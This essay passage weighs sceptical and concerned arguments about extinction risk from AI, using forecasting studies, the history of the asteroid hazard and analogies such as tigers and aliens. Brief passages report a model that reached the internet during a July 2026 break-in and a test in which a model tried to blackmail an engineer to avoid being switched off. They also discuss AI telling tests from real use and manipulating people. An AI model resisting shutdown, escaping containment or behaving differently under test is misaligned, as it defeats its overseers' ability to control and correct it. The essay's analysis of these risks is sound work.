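The best-known sceptical essays mention science fiction early and then argue on other grounds. Soon after the CAIS statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers at Google or universities in Montreal, replied to it in the magazine *Noema*. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* opens with "a well-known Hollywood plotline". It accepts that extinction by a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility" but argues that it is too unlikely to be a global priority.

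Richards and colleagues draw much of their case from biology. People who worry about AI often point out that humans wiped out less intelligent species. The paper replies that intelligence was not what mattered, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to cause a mass extinction that killed many cleverer organisms. One species destroys another by competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or changing its environment, and they argue that AI does none of these at present. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would presumably try to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene before that happened.

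This is a more specific version of the criticism that the warning neglects infrastructure. But the defence only works if people notice each checkpoint and act on it, despite the money they could make by continuing. A system could also need people without leaving them in charge, and existential risk includes a permanent loss of control. Richards and colleagues do consider that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend the kind of training and software that people already use against phishing, which seems weak protection against something cleverer than its targets.

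Critics also compare the warning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would justify giving up everything to avoid even the most improbable disaster. The comparison is a sound objection to the claim that preventing extinction must come first even if the chance of it is one in a billion. It does not apply to someone who thinks the chance is 5%, because people buy insurance against much less likely events, so the disagreement with that person is about how likely extinction is.

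An essay in the online magazine Persuasion, by a writer who has worked with computers since nearly the start of the industry, opposes a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence and disputes three assumptions behind the warning. It argues that intelligence is a judgement like "beauty" rather than a measurable quantity, since a chatbot can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. It also argues that no process of self-improvement can accelerate forever, and that machines will not spontaneously develop their own goals.

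The warning could be right even if the first two assumptions are wrong. An AI system could be better than people at research, persuasion and computer security even if no single scale measured all three. Self-improvement could also level off, as the author expects, far above human ability. The objection about goals matters more, because the whole argument depends on misalignment.

The author suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the sentence becomes. AI might help to design vaccines or prevent famines, and losing those benefits would be a serious drawback of a ban. But AI could be both useful and dangerous, so its possible benefits are weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

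Ball is more concerned with the forecasts themselves. He argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their forecasts less reliable. He also complains that nobody asked Evan Hubinger, an engineer at Anthropic, how he arrived at a 10% or greater chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. The number seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

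Nobody can have a track record of correct human extinction forecasts, because no one would be left to check them. But people who forecast survival have no useful record either, since every species that died out had survived until then. The complaint about numbers also applies to both sides. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains why with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two do not, but you have not seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and a single figure would hide how little you know. On this view, Hubinger's 10% is too precise, and so is a confident claim that the risk is close to zero.

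Ball was just as unimpressed when Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 after CNN asked him how AI could cause extinction. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed poor security at OpenAI. Its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Even so, the incident showed that being able to switch a model off is not much help if nobody is monitoring it.

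### What divides informed people

If sceptics mainly thought that superhuman AI belonged in films, they should expect it never to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, who disagreed sharply about the risk. They read, talked and made forecasts for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks.

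The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was tiny.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
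| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century, so they accepted the part of the warning that sounds most like science fiction. They doubted that AI would far surpass people soon, that it would often acquire deadly goals, that it could easily kill everyone, and that society would respond badly. The last row of the table covers a wider range of harms than extinction, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. This partly explains why the two groups were so close there.

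Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that arguments with several logical steps help anyone to predict the future. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and began from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, a comparison that Richards and colleagues reject. Lack of effort doesn't explain the disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

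The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would.

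With 22 participants, the study can't show how common these views are. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported much work on AI risk, funded the study, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. But the study shows that well-informed people can reject a high probability of extinction without relying on the resemblance to films. Several of the sceptics also considered their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

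### Is there a normal future?

The sceptics' expectation of slow change is a better reason for doubt than a feeling that the warning sounds silly, but it relies on a similar idea of what is normal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 essay that every view of humanity's long-run future is strange. If people or their machines eventually settle the galaxy and last for billions of years, everyone alive today belongs to the very beginning of that history, even if the expansion takes another 100,000 years to start. If it never happens, something must stop it permanently, such as extinction or a lasting limit on technology, and that is also a strange thing to predict.

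In a companion essay, Karnofsky also pointed out that an economy growing by 2% a year would multiply by about 10<sup>70</sup> in 8,200 years, which is probably more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth on the scale of the past two centuries must therefore be a brief episode.

Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects the warning because it is strange, since the alternatives are strange too. It is much less useful for judging timing. A forecaster who expects AI to displace humans in 2450 can accept the whole argument and still think this century will be fairly ordinary.

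AI has already made some science fiction real. The Persuasion essay describes telling a self-driving Tesla, "Please take me to the grocery store", and the car working out which shop is meant. A film audience in the 1980s would have recognised that as a scene from the future, but the essay presents it as a natural step in the history of programming. Such examples disprove the claim that machines in films never become real, but they can't show which fictional machine will be next. Anyone can make an equally long list of inventions that have stayed in fiction, such as time machines.

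### How astronomers got past the "giggle factor"

Asteroid impacts are a useful test of whether resembling science fiction makes a warning less believable, because they were a film plot long before governments took them seriously. Film-makers have used them since *When Worlds Collide* (1951), and novelists began much earlier, according to a University of Nottingham blog. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's search for dangerous objects, said that when astronomers raised the subject, "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" He called this reaction "the giggle factor", according to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), which quotes him.

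In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, who took part in many of the events, recorded how attitudes to asteroid impacts changed. Astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit in 1932, and in 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard described what might happen if one hit. Other eminent scientists repeated the point over the next three decades with little effect. In the late 1960s a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid, but nothing came of their plan. Novelists took up the subject in the 1970s.

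Physical evidence changed scientists' minds first. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that rocks at Gubbio in Italy contained a layer of iridium, a metal rare on the Earth's surface but common in asteroids. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had struck 65 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs. Rocks from the Moon had already helped scientists calculate how often large objects hit, and in 1981 a NASA workshop compared the danger of impacts with that of other natural disasters. Around 1991 geologists recognised the crater at Chicxulub in Mexico.

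Many scientists accepted the ancient impact before they would discuss a modern one. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present danger of impacts, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs. They eventually allowed a poster but not a talk.

Politicians became interested around 1990, when a committee of the US House of Representatives told NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids. Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for mentioning the danger in a speech. In 1992 weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, attended a closed meeting at Los Alamos. Sceptics suspected that they wanted a new use for missile defence and that astronomers wanted new telescopes. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) later examined the connection between asteroid research and "the legitimization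 of war in space". NASA kept its distance. In early 1993 only 25% of Americans had heard of the asteroid hazard.

In July 1994, the pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, leaving dark spots as large as the Earth, visible through a small telescope. Before the last piece had hit, Congress asked NASA for a search plan. NASA sent one in 1995 but advised against carrying it out because of the cost, and Congress held no hearings on it.

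Progress resumed in 1998 after astronomers wrongly announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. That summer the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* reached a huge audience. In Seattle Astronomy's *Avoiding asteroid armageddon* (2013), Yeomans credits "those two dreadful movies" with prompting people to contact Congress, which then asked NASA what it was doing. Chapman's dates suggest that the films were only part of the reason, because the false alarm had already revived interest in Congress. Still, the films seem to have helped the warning more than they hurt it.

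The ridicule faded slowly. American astronomers were still complaining about the giggle factor in late 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. But NASA had by then accepted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal at the end of 2010, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast's *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. Astronomers loosely call the whole effort "Spaceguard", a name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its course, a mission that IET's *Averting Armageddon* compares to the plot of the film *Armageddon*.

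People had been wrong to treat laughter as evidence about asteroids. Astronomers won the argument because they found the remains of an earlier impact, calculated how often such impacts occur, and then, by luck, saw one happen elsewhere. Researchers who warn about superhuman AI have no earlier case and no such rate. The danger from asteroids also turned out to be small. Chapman put the chance of an impact by an object more than a kilometre wide at about one in 1,000 per century, and astronomers know of nothing on a collision course with the Earth.

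### False alarms

Astronomers were right about the general danger of impacts but made mistakes about particular objects. In 1992 Brian Marsden of Harvard mistakenly announced a possible impact by Comet Swift-Tuttle in the following century. The alarm about 2028 lasted a single day before astronomers corrected it. Chapman worried that such errors would make the public less likely to believe a genuine prediction, but they did not change the estimate of how often impacts occur. Similarly, a failed prediction that superhuman AI will arrive by a certain year does not show that the danger is imaginary, although repeated misses should reduce confidence in the forecaster.

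Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is a clearer case of a failed warning. Ehrlich, a biologist, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines occurred, but farmers increased food production faster than the population grew, and deaths never reached that scale. He had relevant expertise and extrapolated from a real trend, but he badly underestimated how well people would respond. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study could be making the same mistake. Three of the six who lowered their estimates of AI risk did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention.

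The "millennium bug", or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, electricity and transport. Governments and companies spent large sums on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only minor problems. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries that did much less also had little trouble. Others replied that the repairs had worked, and that those countries relied less on computers or benefited from corrected software made elsewhere. When people act on a warning, they can't tell from a quiet outcome alone whether the warning was wrong.

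Resemblance to fiction would have been a poor guide to which of these warnings were right. Asteroids had appeared in novels and were a real danger. Overpopulation had too, including in Harry Harrison's *Make Room! Make Room!* two years before Ehrlich's book, but the predicted famines never came. The millennium bug began as a dull problem with dates, and people still disagree about how serious it was.

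### Events that have never happened before

Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy looked for a better way to judge warnings in their 2017 book, *Warnings*. They studied seven experts whose warnings were ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call such people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The second half covers seven possible future catastrophes, including asteroid impacts and AI, and presents Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra.

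One of their explanations is "first occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss an event because it has never happened before. Clarke told Big Think, for example, that Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, warned that a terrorist group might take over large cities and rule territory bigger than many countries. No such group had ever done so, and officials thought he was exaggerating, but Islamic State later did it. Clarke also said in the interview that people giggle about asteroids partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow one up. This conflicts with Yeomans's account of the films, although a film could easily make some people laugh and others write to Congress.

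*Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), Garber's review of a book by Clarke and Eddy, explains that they judge a new warning using a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors. The factors concern the person giving the warning, the people who could act on it, the issue and the critics. Some of them help predict whether officials will ignore a warning rather than whether it is true. For example, an outlandish claim is easy to ignore, but that doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

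Clarke's more useful tests are whether the person giving the warning is a recognised expert, relies on data, has not predicted disasters before, and asks colleagues to find the error. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* quotes Clarke on what happens next, "They could never prove my data wrong." Hinton and Bengio meet some of these tests well, since they are distinguished researchers who became alarmed late in their careers, but Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than two decades. The data test is difficult for all three, because much of the argument that AI could cause extinction rests on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet.

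Clarke and Eddy also chose their cases in a way that makes the method look better than it is. Clarke says they noticed that investigations after disasters almost always found an expert who had predicted them. Nobody investigates disasters that didn't happen, so their cases leave out experts who warned of those just as confidently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten disasters happened and a different ignored expert had predicted each one, while 990 other ignored experts predicted disasters that never came. An investigation of any of the ten would find an expert who had been right, yet only 1% of the ignored experts would have been.

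Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, raises this objection from experience. The book praises an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, but thousands of similarly competent people warn about one company or another. The reviewer ignores most of them because the good warnings look so much like the bad ones. The reviewer also applied the coefficient to the warnings about Bernie Madoff's fraud, one of the book's own cases, and found that they would have received fairly low priority. For other warnings, the result was only "maybe".

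Asking for better data before acting would rule out many false alarms, but for an event that has never happened, the data may come too late. Clarke describes raising this problem with James Hansen, a climate scientist whose forecasts of sea level rise went well beyond the official ones. Critics said Hansen was making leaps of faith instead of following the scientific method. He replied that a proper experiment would require melting Greenland. That is a fair answer, but people with much weaker evidence can give it too.

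## What do comparisons with pandemics, asteroids and aliens convey, and where do they mislead?

Nobody has seen a superhuman AI, so people who warn about one usually compare it with something their listeners can picture. They have used pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, aliens and a tiger cub, while sceptics tend to use aeroplanes. Each comparison also suggests things the speaker did not mean.

### How an analogy works

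An analogy starts from a few features that a familiar case shares with an unfamiliar one, and encourages the listener to assume that they share others. If someone says that AI is like a virus because both can copy themselves, a listener may also assume that AI spreads by accident, that most people will recover from it, and that scientists can develop a vaccine. The speaker may have meant only the copying, but the listener can't tell where the similarity ends.

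Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collected 55 analogies for a 2023 review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them into five groups:

- what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick)
- how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids")
- how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave)
- what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity)
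- what side effects it has (a pollutant, a cause of existential risk)

Maas argues that different analogies lead to different rules. Officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which may do nothing about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. Similarly, people who call data "oil" tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while people who call it labour think it should belong to those who generated it.

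Maas argues that an analogy can leave out an important trait of the technology or suggest one it doesn't have, and that a listener who has heard only one analogy may forget that the speaker could have picked another. Maas still doesn't think people could do without analogies, or that any of them is simply wrong.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

The 2023 CAIS statement placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison conveys how large the danger is supposed to be and suggests that AI is a matter for governments, which already monitor diseases, negotiate arms treaties and inspect nuclear plants. Hardly anyone thinks that work is silly, so the comparison probably helps most with people inclined to laugh at warnings about AI.

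A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking said pandemics are a useful example because epidemiologists had warned before the last one that it was a matter of when, not if, and it then quickly changed the whole world. The guest also complained that people have done little since to protect themselves against another. This is not a very encouraging precedent, because experts gave the warning and the institutions already existed.

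Every pandemic so far has left most people alive, so a listener may picture a few terrible years followed by recovery. A virus also has no goals. It can evolve until a vaccine no longer works, but it doesn't try to stop people from designing a new one. The argument about loss of control is largely about an AI system that might try to stop the people working to contain it.

Scholars have examined the nuclear comparison more thoroughly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, can do great good or harm, and matter to military planners. They also acknowledge large differences. A bomb needs rare physical material, whereas AI is software. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start,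 but private companies lead the development of AI and sell it for use across the economy. After Hiroshima, people agreed about what the bomb could do, but there is no such agreement about AI.

The comparison often leads people to propose an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023. Critics doubt that inspectors could keep track of software that changes quickly and exists in many places at once. Some researchers therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. This match is also imperfect, because chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and once somebody releases a trained model, other people can copy it without buying the chips that trained it.

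Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because history can also teach people what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it would have made the American lead permanent. A treaty on superhuman AI could fail for the same reason if it made the current ranking of countries permanent.

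The most relevant part of nuclear history for someone trying to warn the public is the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had seen one. One of them, Leo Szilard, urged his colleagues to keep their research secret and alerted politicians to the danger. Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, studied his efforts and found that their success was limited or ambiguous at best.

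But the words "nuclear war" make people think of weapons that already exist and that destroyed two cities in 1945, rather than of that period. Those weapons do nothing until a person decides to use them, so a listener may conclude that AI is dangerous only in the hands of a reckless or malicious user. Misuse is a real danger, but that listener would miss the separate danger of losing control of AI.

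Some listeners reject the comparison outright. One American who disagreed with the CAIS statement in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Moss, who analysed the comments, noticed that "alongside" in the statement could mean that AI matters exactly as much as nuclear war, that the two are roughly in the same class, or only that AI belongs on the list. Moss could not tell whether the comparison had made anyone less worried about AI.

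### Asteroids

Comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war convey urgency poorly because neither has a set date. Bengio instead contrasted AI with climate change, telling New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. An asteroid conveys urgency more vividly, because astronomers can announce the day it will arrive.

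The best-known version comes from the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and published the essay in *TIME* a month after the institute's letter calling for a pause. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably hurry to deflect it. He then cited a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of doing the same. (The median was 5% on the question from the 2023 survey described earlier.)

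According to Tegmark, people had responded to AI with denial, mockery and resignation, as they do in *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film about scientists who can't get anyone to care that a comet is about to hit the Earth. The film-makers meant it as a satire on climate change, but Tegmark used it to list excuses for dismissing warnings about AI. In his analogy, people who think superhuman AI is impossible are saying "There is no asteroid". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2016, which Tegmark likened to saying that the asteroid wouldn't hit us for a long time.

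The comparison works well as satire because an asteroid is a simple problem. It threatens everybody, it has a deadline, and there is no villain for political parties to argue about. The natural response is for all countries to pay for one large engineering project.

The asteroid comparison can make superhuman AI seem inevitable, an attitude Tegmark criticises at the end of his essay. An asteroid would arrive whatever people did, but superhuman AI will arrive only if companies pay for it and engineers build it, and they could decide not to.

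Nobody profits from an ordinary asteroid either, so the film adds a businessman who wants to mine the comet, and Tegmark's list includes "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". Mining is a weak stand-in for the benefits of AI, which might include new medicines and give sensible people good reason to want it.

Tegmark also mocks the race with China as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". No country would compete to be hit by an asteroid. Governments and companies compete over AI because they expect to control it, and the comparison holds only if they are wrong.

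An asteroid has no goals, so Tegmark had to drop the comparison when he explained how AI could kill everyone. He used the West African black rhino instead. People didn't hate the rhino, but they drove it to extinction because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns. This example illustrates misaligned goals much better. Its main weakness is that rhinos had no part in designing people, whereas developers have some influence over an AI system's goals.

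LeCun tries to reassure people by saying that doom from AI is less likely than an asteroid strike. Asteroid comparisons can either warn or reassure, because a large impact would be terrible but is very rare.

### Calculated and guessed probabilities

Tegmark's imaginary astronomers differ from real ones in an important way, because real astronomers don't find the chance of an impact by asking each other for opinions. In December 2024 they discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4, which seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. The probability rose to about 3% in February 2025 and then fell almost to zero within about a week. (The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, so it could have destroyed a city but not humanity.)

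Astronomers work out such a figure from the object's orbit. They measure its position several times, but each measurement is slightly uncertain, so they can only calculate a range of places where it might be on the day. The figure is the share of that range that the Earth takes up.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the range is a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every position on it equally likely. The chance of an impact is 1%. More observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. The estimated chance can easily rise and then fall like this for an asteroid that is going to miss, so the fall in February 2025 did not mean that anyone had exaggerated.

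An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth can be calculated from its orbit, but estimates of extinction from AI have no comparable basis. When an interviewer asked Hinton in July 2025 about a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, he agreed with the figure but called such numbers "all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). On a podcast, he said that his usual estimate of 10–20% means nobody has a clue what will happen. He was sure only that the chance is more than 1% and less than 99%, according to Keen On's summary of the conversation, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*.

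Astronomers with the same observations will calculate nearly the same probability of an asteroid impact, whereas AI researchers with access to the same evidence have put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to 99%. Comparing a 10% risk from AI to the risk from an asteroid may therefore make the AI figure seem far more precise than it is. It may also lead people to wait for a better estimate. That would be reasonable for a newly discovered asteroid, since a few more weeks of observation usually settle whether it will hit, but no planned observation will settle the question about AI.

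### Aliens

In 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. They admitted that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, then asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Surely, they argued, nobody would reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought people were treating AI in more or less this way, with only a few nonprofit institutes doing serious research on the dangers.

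Unlike comparisons with pandemics, bombs and asteroids, the alien comparison conveys the main idea, that the danger would come from a mind more capable than ours. It is also a reply to people who say that AI is not a threat yet, because it would make sense to start preparing now even if the aliens were 30 years away. The four scientists wanted research, which the comparison supports quite well.

The obvious drawback of the alien comparison is that alien visitors are themselves science fiction. People who already associate the warning with *The Terminator* now have a second film to associate it with. The message from space also treats the arrival as certain, although many sceptics doubt that superhuman AI will arrive soon, or at all.

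Nobody knows how aliens would behave. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) recalls in *Intelligent Machines* that Hawking warned in 2010, based on human history, that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us. For anyone who shares Hawking's reasoning, comparing AI to aliens therefore depends on comparing aliens to people.

Aliens would also have goals that they had formed without us. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems largely on human writing and try, imperfectly, to shape how those systems behave. This could make AI safer than aliens, or it could just make its differences from us harder to notice.

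Hinton was concerned about the second possibility in 2023, when he told The Spectator that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't realised because the aliens spoke such good English (*Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*). The 2014 article was about preparing for a future event, whereas Hinton was talking about chatbots people were already using.

On the podcast, he argued that people should be as concerned as if they had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. The 2014 article left the aliens' intentions open, but an invasion fleet is hostile by definition. The comparison also makes people think about weapons and defence instead of goals, a mistake Yudkowsky blamed on films.

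### The tiger cub and the mother

Geoffrey Hinton's most popular comparison is to a tiger cub rather than anything from science fiction. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he said the best way to understand the situation "emotionally" is that we are like somebody with a very cute tiger cub. He said that person should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

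The cub comparison is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger because today's AI makes silly mistakes, since a cub's clumsiness is little guide to how dangerous the adult will be. It also puts the burden of proof on the owner, who has to be sure that the animal is safe. By July 2025 Hinton was adding that this cub "can already blackmail you", referring to an AI model that, in a test scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off.

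People know what a tiger cub turns into because they have watched many grow up, but sceptics dispute what superhuman AI would turn into. Tigers also kill by instinct, whereas the argument about AI concerns goals. In the July interview, Hinton said that AI systems would get a "self-preservation instinct", then corrected himself and explained that they would work out that they need to survive to achieve anything else.

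A tiger is stronger than its keeper but less intelligent, so zoos can confine adult tigers for years in good cages. A listener could reasonably conclude that AI companies just need better cages, but Hinton's main worry is that people won't be able to confine something more intelligent than themselves.

In August 2025 he suggested a very different model: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). He considers a mother the only example we have of a more powerful being that looks after a weaker one, and he wants researchers to build something like maternal care into AI. He doesn't think trying to keep a cleverer system submissive will work. But unlike a baby, we would have to design the mother, and nobody yet knows how to make a machine care reliably, or reliably act as if it did.

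Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub suggests that people should probably get rid of it, while his comparison to a mother with her baby suggests that they need it to stay. He could consistently believe that AI is dangerous by default and that researchers might be able to make it caring, but someone who had heard only the tiger comparison would be unlikely to guess the second belief.

### The sceptics' comparisons

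LeCun prefers to compare AI to aircraft. In a comment reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he wrote that worrying about how to align superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. He thinks mistakes along the way may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity.

In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet in 1960, put a thousand people in it without any tests, and hope that it didn't blow up. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to fail, but making one safe took decades of work that few outsiders could follow. He has also compared regulating AI now to regulating jet travel in the 1920s, according to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, which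 quotes him as saying that the debate is premature until somebody has a design that can learn as well as a cat.

LeCun is right that engineers can't do detailed safety work on a machine when they have no idea how it will function. But aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied the crashes, none of which threatened humanity as a whole. If the first serious failure of a superhuman AI were permanent, nobody could correct the design afterwards. A capable AI system might also be able to tell a test from real use, which an engine can't do.

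LeCun could reply that smaller failures will come first and that developers will learn from them. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports this to some extent, because OpenAI could study what had gone wrong. We can't infer from the history of jets whether such useful warnings will always come before an irreversible AI failure.

That incident also makes 1920 look like the wrong date. Nobody had a jet engine to inspect then, but companies now have AI systems that can break into other companies. The jet of 1960 is a closer match, and that comparison would justify strict rules, since regulators don't let an airliner carry passengers until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe. In May 2026 LeCun still called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some teenagers depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI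 age* (2026).

The Persuasion essay compares AI with a longer list of inventions, including the printing press, railways, radio, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. Governments learned to regulate all of these with clear standards, so the author expects the same approach to work again. But none of those inventions could make its own plans, and the people who warn about AI consider this the important difference.

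*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues that modern deep learning is fundamentally new and that people don't understand it well enough to make confident comparisons. Its author is "deeply suspicious" of articles which argue that AI is nothing new because it is just like something else. This is a fair criticism of comparing AI to the printing press, but it applies equally to comparing AI to asteroids or tigers.

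Campaigners also draw on aviation. ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions*, a guide for people who want to discuss the risk with others, suggests answering "This sounds like science fiction" with historical examples. For instance, it quotes the astronomer Simon Newcomb as ruling out practical long-distance flight in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. Newcomb's example shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, and LeCun's shows that engineers can make a dangerous machine safe, but neither settles what will happen with AI.

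### One in ten within ten years

Suppose a speaker puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at one in ten, then adds one of these comparisons. The table shows what a listener might reasonably conclude. These conclusions are guesses, not survey results.

| Comparison | What the listener might conclude | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | It could come in any decade, and most people would survive | Watch for outbreaks and keep supplies ready |
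| Nuclear war | It depends on a few leaders, and the odds change with each crisis | Negotiate and inspect |
| Asteroid | It will either hit or miss, and scientists will soon know which | Keep observing and prepare to deflect it |
| Aliens | They have a one in ten chance of coming, or they are certainly coming and may be hostile | Prepare for their arrival |
| Tiger cub | The danger is small now and will grow each year | Get rid of it or build a strong cage |
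| Jet airliner | The design isn't ready for passengers | Keep testing and fixing it |

The same figure also implies different risks over time, depending on the comparison. If a pandemic had a one in ten chance of happening in each decade, independently, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The danger from a particular asteroid is over once it has missed. Ten peaceful years with a tiger cub would not be reassuring if the animal were still growing.

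Listeners can also misunderstand what the percentage refers to. In the Digital Watch transcript, Hinton and his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, had to clarify that they meant a 20% chance that the tiger would eat everyone, not a certainty that it would eat 20% of people.

Most of the comparisons hide the fact that an estimate for AI combines two separate judgements, the chance that somebody builds a superhuman system in that time and the chance that it causes extinction if they do. Three people could all say "one in ten" and disagree about nearly everything else:

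| Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of extinction if they do | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

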